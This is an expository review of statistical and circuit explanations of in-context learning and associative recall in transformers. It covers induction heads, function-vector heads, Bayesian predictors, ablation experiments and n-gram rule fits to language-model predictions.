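# Statistical and circuit explanations of in-context learning and associative recall in transformers

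## Two ways to explain what a transformer does with its context

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes in text and estimates what comes next. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a reasonably capable model continues with "Cairo". The prompt doesn't contain the word "Cairo" or an instruction to name capitals, and processing it doesn't change the model's parameters. What would count as an explanation of the answer?

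A statistical account starts from the training data. Written text contains many lists of matched pairs and mentions countries near their capitals, so any model that predicts such text well should predict "Cairo" here. A circuit account names the components of the network that compute the answer, and researchers test it by altering those components.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the text it can process at once is its context window. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has about six billion of them. At each position the model outputs a next-token distribution, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training lowers the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the next token is "Cairo" and the model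 gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

Between input and output sits a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, layer $\ell$ does this:

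$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can delete or replace one and see how the model's output changes.

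Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Suppose there are three positions and each vector has two entries. The query at the last position is (1, 2), and the keys at the three positions are (0, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding the products gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant.) The head then raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, which gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted average is (0.91, 0.33). The head multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the last position. The queries and keys determine how much weight each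 position gets, while the values determine what information the head moves from it. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separate circuits within each head.

### Some probability

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, such as "Barack Obama", and bigram statistics record how often one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is reproduce the bigram probabilities of its training text.

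A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next item depends only on the present one. An example is a weather model in which rain follows rain with probability 0.7, regardless of the weather on earlier days.

Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of possible sources of evidence by multiplying each source's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose urn A holds 80% red balls, urn B holds 20%, and a coin toss decides which urn to draw from. Drawing one red ball raises the probability of urn A from 0.5 to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

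### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning means that a model uses material in the prompt to predict better while its weights stay fixed. Researchers measure it in two ways, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

One measure of in-context learning is how far the loss falls along a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compare the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, explain why some fall is expected. They write the total training loss as a sum with one term per position. Minimising the sum drives each term down to the uncertainty that the source leaves about the next token, given all the tokens before it. If the source's statistics do not change along the sequence, more context never raises that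 uncertainty, so the loss should not rise with context for any architecture that fits the data well.

How fast the loss falls depends on the process that generates the tokens. For tosses of a biased coin, the loss does not fall at all, because earlier tosses carry no information about later ones. For a process of 0s and 1s that never produces two 1s in a row, the loss reaches its minimum after one token. For a process that always produces an even number of 1s between two 0s, the loss decays exponentially. The transformers that Riechers and colleagues trained on such processes converged to the predicted curves.

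The other measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model correctly completes a new example of a task after seeing several worked ones, as in the capitals prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper made this sense of in-context learning famous in 2020. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled chosen components (ablation) in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on one group of heads, which carry a summary of the task. In models above 345 million parameters, the fall in loss depended more on a different group, the induction heads, though that gap narrowed as models grew. An explanation of one measure may therefore explain little of the other.

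Associative recall and in-weights learning are simpler abilities. In associative recall, the model looks up a pairing in the context. After a passage containing A followed by B, it predicts B when A appears again. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, give the example "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right continuation is 3. In-weights learning is prediction from associations stored in the weights during training.

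The capitals prompt requires both the context and the weights, since the examples show the relation but the model has to have learned the name of Egypt's capital in training. To measure how well a model uses its context and how well it recalls from its weights, experimenters build separate tests that it can pass in only one of these ways. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a small model sees four token pairs and then a query. One test uses only rare tokens, so the model has to find the answer among the four pairs. The other uses only common tokens and leaves the queried pair out of the context, so the model has to recall the answer from its weights.

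### Three kinds of statistical account

The simplest statistical explanation predicts the next token from counts in the corpus, the body of training text. For example, the predicted probability of "Cairo" after "Egypt:" is the share of all occurrences of "Egypt:" in the corpus that "Cairo" follows. Long contexts rarely recur word for word, so *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) also allows rules that skip some tokens or accept any token in their place, and looks for the rule that comes closest to each of the transformer's predictions. Nguyen presents this as a description after the fact and does not address in-context learning. Such counts do not readily explain how a model can complete made-up pairings that occur nowhere in the corpus.

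A more ambitious kind of explanation describes what an ideal reasoner would predict, given a model of how the data arose. In the urn example, a reasoner who knows that only urns A and B exist uses the draws to infer which one is in play. After ten red balls in a row, it is all but certain of urn A and gives the next red a probability of 0.80. A reasoner who starts out thinking that every mixture of red and other balls is equally likely adds one to the count of red balls and one to the count of others, which gives 11/12, or about 0.92. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls these the memorising and the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor does better on sequences from the training urns but can go badly wrong with an unfamiliar urn, where the generalising predictor still works.

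The remaining accounts use properties of the data to explain why training produces one habit rather than another, which accounts based on counts or ideal inference do not explain. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied properties including how often items recur in clusters within a sequence (burstiness) and how many rare classes the training set contains. Few-shot accuracy on new classes rose with both, while in-weights learning fell. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) theoretically analysed a simplified model in which a gate chooses between an in-context and an in-weight predictor. They found simple properties of the data under which in-context learning first appears and later fades.

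### What a circuit account claims

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a circuit account into a "where", which is a subset of the network's components and connections, and a "what", which is a simple algorithm whose steps match the states of those components. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it.

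Literal copying would be enough for associative recall, but it cannot produce "Cairo". Todd and colleagues looked for heads that carry information about the task itself, and their tasks included matching countries to capitals. They gave GPT-J prompts with the answers shuffled, so the examples showed no consistent relation. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They kept the ten heads with the largest effect, out of 448, and summed their average outputs into a single vector for each task.

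### Three tests

The same three questions apply to either kind of account.

Wurgaft and colleagues modelled a transformer's prediction as a blend of the memorising and generalising predictors, in proportions that depend on the length of training and the number of different tasks in the training set. With three fitted parameters, and without using the network's weights, the blend closely matched the outputs of small transformers in three settings. The rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, the share of variance explained was 0.97 for linear regression, and agreement was 0.92 for a classification task. In these settings the two predictors cover nearly everything the model does, which is unlikely to be true for natural text.

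One test of an explanation is whether it predicts behaviour that nobody used to build it. In the same framework, memorising predictors reach a lower loss on the training tasks but are more complex, and a network favours simple solutions until enough evidence accumulates against them. A transformer should therefore often generalise first and memorise later, and the delay should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this growth, though the last two data points deviated from the predicted curve.

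A cruder forecast can still be informative. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that predicted from the objective of next-token prediction that models would do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29.

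One way to test an account is to change what it names and see whether the behaviour changes. For a circuit, this means intervening on components. Todd and colleagues added their task vector to GPT-J while it read a query with no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples. So the vector carries a large part of what the examples supply, though not all of it. The result doesn't explain how later layers then find the answer. For a statistical account, the test requires changing the training data and training again, as Chan and colleagues did.

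An intervention with little effect is harder to interpret than one with a large effect, because other components may compensate for the disabled one. Interpretability researchers call this the Hydra effect. A small drop in performance therefore does not prove that the component was unused.

### Why a good fit can leave the explanation open

Statistical and circuit accounts can both be correct about the same model because they explain it at different levels. Ku and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Under this distinction, Bayesian models describe the problem, while induction heads belong to the parts. However, a successful explanation at one level leaves most questions at the other open.

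This is partly because scores are coarse. One predictor might give "Cairo" a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99, and an accuracy test would mark both correct. A critic of an early Bayesian account, quoted in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, made a similar point, that a model can get the best possible score, as an ideal reasoner does, without behaving like one.

Comparing whole distributions is a stricter test, but it still does not reveal the mechanism. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) proves that a simplified version of Mamba, which keeps a running memory of fixed size and has no attention heads, can exactly match the ideal predictor for Markov chains on every sequence. That predictor applies the add-to-the-counts rule from the urns separately to each current state. A transformer that matched it equally well would have the same statistical explanation but a quite different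 circuit.

Even within one network, the circuit may not be unique. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate circuits, and many reproduced its behaviour without error. They also tested two different algorithms against the network's internal states, and both matched perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct circuits that implement the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that this is not limited to toy networks.

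Circuit explanations are also incomplete. Chan and colleagues found that the same transformer architecture acquires in-context learning from some training distributions but not others, so even a full description of the successful model's circuits would not show which features of the training data produced that ability.

Researchers can test rival explanations by using inputs for which they predict different outputs. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), standard transformers and a variant using latest exact match attention both learned associative recall on sequences where each key had one partner. The experimenters then gave a key several different partners in the same context. The variant predicted the most recent partner, while the standard transformers spread their probability over the alternatives.

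## Induction heads in language models

If a token has appeared once before in the text, a transformer can recall what followed it by using two attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues worked this out from the weights of a two-layer model with attention heads and no feed-forward networks. It is harder to determine how much in-context learning the same circuit explains in large models, and the answer has changed since 2021.

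### The circuit, step by step

Nothing in ordinary English suggests what follows the tokens "moth lamp fern moth", but a model that uses the context should predict "lamp", which came after the first "moth".

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes the earlier token's identity into the residual stream. Position 2, which at first encoded only its own token, "lamp", now also encodes that the token before it was "moth".

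In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, "moth". It computes its keys from the previous-token head's output, so the key at each position encodes the token before it.

| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Matches the query "moth"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moth | (nothing came before) | no |
| 2 | lamp | moth | yes |
| 3 | fern | lamp | no |
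| 4 | moth | fern | no |

If the matching position gets a score of 5 and the others get 0, position 2 receives 98% of the attention. The value at position 2 encodes "lamp", and the head adds it to the residual stream at position 4, which raises the probability of "lamp" as the next token. The first "moth" gets almost no attention, even though it is the same word as the current token, because each position's key encodes the preceding token.

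When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction heads in this model attend to a marker at the start and contribute almost nothing. When the token has appeared several times with different successors, a head can act as a statistical induction head, spreading its attention over all of them to estimate how often each one followed.

The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving the model a string of random tokens three times over, so that knowing which words go together would not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. In a comment published with the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a stricter test on similar two-layer models. His group replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained.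 Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule preserved about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter unexplained even in these small models.

A single attention layer ordinarily can't do any of this. The attention score between two positions depends only on what the residual stream holds at those positions, and in the first layer that is little more than the two tokens. The last "moth" would need to attend to "lamp" because "lamp" came after an earlier "moth", but position 2 doesn't yet contain that information. A one-layer model can learn a fixed table of adjustments, such as raising the probability of C when the current token is B and A occurred somewhere earlier. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied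 earlier tokens, but only to places where the training statistics made them plausible. Such a head could copy an earlier surname to the position after "Mrs", since surnames usually follow "Mrs", but it couldn't learn from one passage that "lamp" follows "moth".

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before:

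$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training adjusts $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ maps it to a proportion between 0 and 1. The blend supplies the one-step shift without an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed the large drop in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

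Transformers can produce the same behaviour in other ways. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

### Scoring a head

Reading a circuit off the weights is much harder in a model with hundreds of heads and with feed-forward networks between them. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's probability (copying).

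Yin and Steinhardt compute the prefix-matching score, which they call the induction score, on 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ followed by the same 50 again, $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

Here $a(x \to y)$ is the attention weight from $x$ to $y$. In "moth lamp fern moth lamp fern", the sum includes the weight from the second "moth" to the first "lamp" and the weight from the second "lamp" to the first "fern". Yin and Steinhardt average over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the total attention, which puts the score between 0 and 1. A head that always places 90% of its attention on the correct token scores 0.9.

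The score measures only attention, so copying needs a separate test. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but aren't induction heads, because they lower the probability of the token they attend to.

### The case Olsson and colleagues made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, together with looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might perform most in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant the fall in loss along a text. They summarised it in an in-context learning score:

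$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss at the $n$-th token. Yin and Steinhardt call the same quantity the token-loss difference and reverse the sign, so that a larger number means a larger fall.

The evidence came from 34 transformers with between one and 40 layers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Early in training, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at token 50 (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap widened to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the actual next token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and only a small gap.

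For small models, Olsson and colleagues had evidence beyond timing. They set the output of one head at a time to zero, kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed, and measured the score again. They did this more than 50,000 times across models and stages of training. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all of the score came from induction heads. Removing induction heads also lowered the score in small models with feed-forward networks, but that result is harder to interpret because removing a head can disrupt a later feed-forward layer even if the head itself contributed little to the score.

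Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the large models. Their evidence there was mostly that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, and they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each model. They labelled this evidence correlational. Something else might have caused both changes. For example, heads in different layers could first start working together at this stage of training, which would make other circuits possible too.

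In one suggestive case, a head in the 40-layer model scored 0.94 for prefix matching on random tokens. Given lines such as "purple frog: 2" and "June lion: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit, it placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. This shows that a head that passes the copying test can also do something more abstract, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

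The in-context learning score was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score removes it by subtracting the loss at token 50. A few-shot prompt of ten short word pairs can end by token 50, so the score can miss what a model learns from such a prompt.

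### Function-vector heads and the choice of measure

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. They identified the function-vector heads with the shuffled-answer method of Todd and colleagues. They studied 12 models: seven from the open Pythia series (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four versions of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used 26 of 45 tasks to identify the function-vector heads and the other 19 to test the effect of removing heads, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt.

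Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap. When Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by each score, seven of the 12 models had no head in both lists, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing many heads with high induction scores will therefore also remove some good function-vector heads.

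This overlap probably misled earlier studies. Yin and Steinhardt first removed the highest-scoring heads of each type by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the experiment, but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads whenever they removed induction heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of damage. The difference between the two groups grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally.

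The two groups' order of importance reversed in the larger models when measured by the token-loss difference on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. In the smallest models, neither group mattered more than random heads. This seems to conflict with the small-model results of Olsson and colleagues, but they removed single heads from models of their own design, so the experiments aren't directly comparable.

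Which heads seem to matter depends partly on where in the text the damage from removing them is measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) removes 9% of heads and measures the damage at each position. It compares an ordinary transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads hurts early predictions more than removing induction heads does. That damage then levels off, while the damage from removing induction heads keeps growing along the text.

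The token-loss difference hardly changes when removing heads raises the loss by a similar amount at early and late positions. If removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.3 at both token 50 and token 500, the difference between the two positions stays the same. If removing another group raises the loss by 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500, the difference shrinks by 0.2, and this group looks far more important even though it did less total damage. In all three architectures, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, so the relative importance of the two types of head also depends on architecture.

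Induction heads still matter in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with synthetic token sequences, in which the next token can be predicted only from the context. Setting all induction heads to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than before, while removing the same number of other heads at random made little difference.

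Function-vector heads may not be a uniform group either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studies three Pythia models on prompts with four examples of a hidden rule and divides these heads into "writers" and "cancellers". The names suggest that writers push towards the answer and cancellers push against it. If so, removing all the heads at once shows only their net effect.

### From induction head to function-vector head

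Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of the seven Pythia models across eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads started with high induction scores, comparable to those of the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

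They offer two conjectures. One is that models learn the simple induction mechanism early in training, and some heads later switch to a more effective mechanism. This fits the order of events and the rise in few-shot accuracy, which starts when induction heads appear and continues long afterwards. It doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

The other conjecture is that these heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention is now divided between several functions. If so, function-vector heads that do little induction should matter less. But accuracy dropped sharply when Yin and Steinhardt removed these heads and spared the induction heads.

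On this evidence, it looks more likely that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, but this remains a conjecture. Removing heads from a trained model shows which heads it uses now, but provides little evidence about which ones it needed during training. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training, or to train on text that contains no copying, and check whether function-vector heads still form.

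### Copying words, roles and rhymes

The induction heads described so far match one token and copy one token. But models split many words into several tokens, and translation requires matching words that share no tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words or names in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Feucht and colleagues used prompts that contained random tokens, then a name made of several tokens, then the same random tokens again, stopping just before the name would repeat. They copied one head's output at that point into a prompt with an unrelated first half, and measured the probability of the name's second token one position later. A head that copies one token at a time should help only with the first token, so a rise for the second suggests that the head carries the whole name. They call the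 heads that pass this test concept induction heads. These heads tend to attend to the last piece of a word, such as "ane" in "windowpane", whereas ordinary induction heads attend to the next piece to be copied.

Removing concept heads and removing token-copying heads had different effects. In the tests, the model had to complete a list that paralleled an earlier list of ten words. In Llama 2, removing the top concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms, but the model could still copy nonsense. Without the top token-copying heads, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. It copied ordinary English words in both conditions, presumably because either kind of head is enough. With 32 token-copying heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. The results were similar in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 but less clear in Pythia.

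A further experiment by Feucht and colleagues shows that concept heads supply the content and function-vector heads supply the task. When they transplanted the output of Llama 2's concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model produced the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. When they transplanted the output of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the German word's meaning but answered in English. The two roles overlap somewhat, because in both Llama models the strongest concept head is also the strongest function-vector head.

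Some patterns require a match on something more abstract than meaning. In "moth lamp moth, fern cup fern, oak pin", the next token should be "oak", but "pin" hasn't occurred before, so a literal induction head has nothing to match. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B ABA and ABB patterns built from arbitrary tokens. After two examples, the model completed the third correctly 95% of the time.

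Yang and colleagues propose a three-stage circuit. Heads in early layers label each token by its role, A or B, based on which tokens in the example are the same. Heads in the middle layers, which they call symbolic induction heads, attend to where the required role occurred in earlier examples and predict the role that comes next. Heads in later layers find the token that fills this role in the current example. To locate the middle stage, the researchers transplanted head outputs between prompts in which the same tokens played different roles, and looked for heads that shifted the prediction from one role to the other.

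Yang and colleagues report that symbolic induction heads are distinct from standard ones, while Feucht and colleagues describe symbolic induction heads as the same thing as function-vector heads. If Feucht and colleagues are right, carrying a summary of the task, as function-vector heads do, may involve a kind of induction over roles instead of words.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examine looser matching in more detail in Claude Haiku 3.5. Their tool for inspecting attention heads, also called HeadVis, breaks an attention score into pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. For literal induction, the pair would be "the current token is X" and "this token came after X". In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main features were an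 "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The head matched on the rhyme, then copied the line break as a literal induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, matched antonyms, or matched "aunt" with "uncle".

This is close to what Olsson and colleagues guessed in 2022, and it complicates the interpretation of later ablations. The induction score counts only matches between identical tokens and, as Luger and colleagues note, misses looser matches. Experiments that pick heads by this score therefore test the importance of literal copying. Yin and Steinhardt's results are strong evidence that literal copying heads do not drive few-shot accuracy in larger models, but they do not show how much looser matching contributes, including inside heads with high function-vector scores.

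Luger and colleagues also warn that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what one would infer from a narrow task. Earlier work had identified one head that measures the width of a line of text, but it also links the two tokens of a year (from "776" back to "1" in 1776) and the pieces of long words. Among years, it attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. The same caution applies to induction heads, because the standard test uses random tokens and removing a head also removes everything else it does.

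### What the circuit leaves open

The circuit explains how a model copies, but not why training builds the circuit or why it appears so abruptly. In another comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum, then a student at the University of Amsterdam, reported that models learn induction easily on synthetic data with contexts of only four tokens. He suspected that the usefulness of induction on a given dataset matters more than anything about the model. Researchers have since used experiments on repeated word pairs to turn this kind of suspicion into predictions about when the heads form.

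The circuit also doesn't determine how much copying should count against what the weights already store. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, an example from Olsson and colleagues, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". Models predicted "Potter" worse after their induction heads had formed than before, because they now gave "Dursley" more probability. The circuit accounts for this pull towards "Dursley", but other parts of the network also add to the same residual stream, including any information they draw from "the Potters" in the sentence before. Training sets the relative strengths. Stronger copying improves predictions of names that recur but worsens predictions of new ones, so the best balance depends on how often words in the training text are followed by the same word as last time.

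## Predicting the next word from counts over the training text

Language models make many predictions without copying from the prompt. Almost any model continues "once upon a" with "time", even if the phrase hasn't occurred earlier in the text, because "time" usually follows it in the training data. An n-gram rule makes such predictions directly from counts of short token sequences. Nguyen measured how many of a transformer's predictions these rules can match, treating the network as a black box.

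### Building a rule

For each token in the context, one of Nguyen's rules keeps it, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. This leaves a search pattern α, and the rule's probability for the next token *t* is

$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\#\{\alpha t\}}{\#\{\alpha *\}}$$

The numerator counts the places in the training text where *t* follows the pattern, and the denominator counts the places where any token does.

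Take the context "the old ferry", with invented counts and only three possible next words:

| Rule | Pattern | Matches | left | sank | waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | the old ferry | 4 | 3 (0.75) | 1 (0.25) | 0 (0.00) |
| Drop "old" | the ferry | 200 | 100 (0.50) | 20 (0.10) | 80 (0.40) |
| Wildcard for "old" | the [any] ferry | 50 | 20 (0.40) | 15 (0.30) | 15 (0.30) |

Suppose a transformer gives these words probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Nguyen compares distributions by their variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Here the distances are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, so the wildcard rule fits best. Top-1 agreement is a cruder measure that depends only on whether the rule and the model have the same most likely token. All three rules agree with the model by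 this measure, because they all rank "left" first.

With up to seven tokens of context, Nguyen has 378 different rules to choose from for each prediction.

### How well the rules fit

Nguyen's main model has 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. On about 22,000 tokens from 100 new stories, the best rule and the model had the same top token 78% of the time. By comparison, the model's top token was the actual next token 69.6% of the time. Measuring the distance between rule and model by the largest difference in any one token's probability, instead of by variational distance, raises the agreement to 79%. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and text from Wikipedia, the agreement is 65% with variational distance and 68% with the largest difference.

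For comparison, Nguyen used simple back-off, which looks up the longest run of final tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text. It agreed with the model 56.7% of the time on TinyStories and 43.9% on Wikipedia. Back-off is at a disadvantage because it makes its prediction without seeing the model's output. Choosing the best number of final tokens after seeing that output raises agreement on TinyStories to 65.6%. Allowing rules to drop tokens raises it to 71.1%, and adding wildcards raises it to 78%. So choosing the context length in hindsight accounts for about 9 of the 21 points between back-off and the full set of rules.

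A large enough set of rules could reach perfect top-1 agreement just by including, for every word in the vocabulary, a rule that always predicts that word, so Nguyen also reports the distances. The average distance to the best rule falls from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the richer rules do fit better. But a distance of 0.27 still means that turning the rule's distribution into the model's would require moving more than a quarter of the probability. On Wikipedia, the average distance is 0.39.

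During training, the model's predictions first move closer to those of all the rules. Later they move away from rules that use four tokens of context or fewer, while still getting closer to those that use six or seven. Nguyen also found that when a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on the stories for too long, its loss on short snippets began to rise, even on snippets from the training data. This makes it possible to detect overfitting without setting any data aside.

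### Which predictions the rules describe

Nguyen trained five models that differed only in the order of their training data and compared their predictions on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. Where the five models agreed, a rule based on the last few tokens usually gave predictions close to all of theirs, even if the full context was rare in the training text. This is informative because the models could have agreed on predictions that no short rule captures. The converse is guaranteed, since two models within 0.1 of the same rule can be at most 0.2 apart.

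*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how closely copies of a Pythia model trained with different random seeds agree over the course of training, for models of 14 to 410 million parameters. The copies became more alike until about step 256, when they mostly reproduced the overall frequencies of words. They then diverged as they began to use context, although each copy kept getting better at predicting text. Around step 2,000, copies of the larger models slowly began to converge again. By the end of training, the copies agreed best on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and agreed less on rare tokens than they had before training.

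The second convergence began at about the time the models started to predict better late in a text than early on, a change that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads. This suggests that models can also agree because the answer is in the prompt. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports a group of tokens on which a small and a large model agree closely, even though the contexts are rare in the training text. For 61% of these tokens, the current token had already appeared in the same sequence, followed by the same next token, compared with 11.2% elsewhere. An induction head could make these predictions. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence for a corpus rule unless one also checks the earlier text for such repeats.

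### Description and explanation

Nguyen picks each rule after seeing the model's prediction, but an explanation would require identifying in advance which rule applies and why. In the ferry example, the counts give no reason to choose the wildcard rule over the other two.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, removed much of this hindsight. They tried to predict the log-probability a model gives to the actual next word from three quantities: how common the word is, how probable it is after the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context's. They fitted one set of weights per checkpoint on about 78,000 words, instead of choosing a rule for every prediction. The fit was almost as good on words they hadn't used to set the weights.

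They applied this to more than 1,400 checkpoints, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, when word frequency dominated, the three quantities explained 86–98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then worsened, most in the largest models, but the quantities still explained at least half of the variance at every checkpoint after the very first steps. As training progressed, the models' predictions correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies, then with two-word counts, and so on up to five-word counts.

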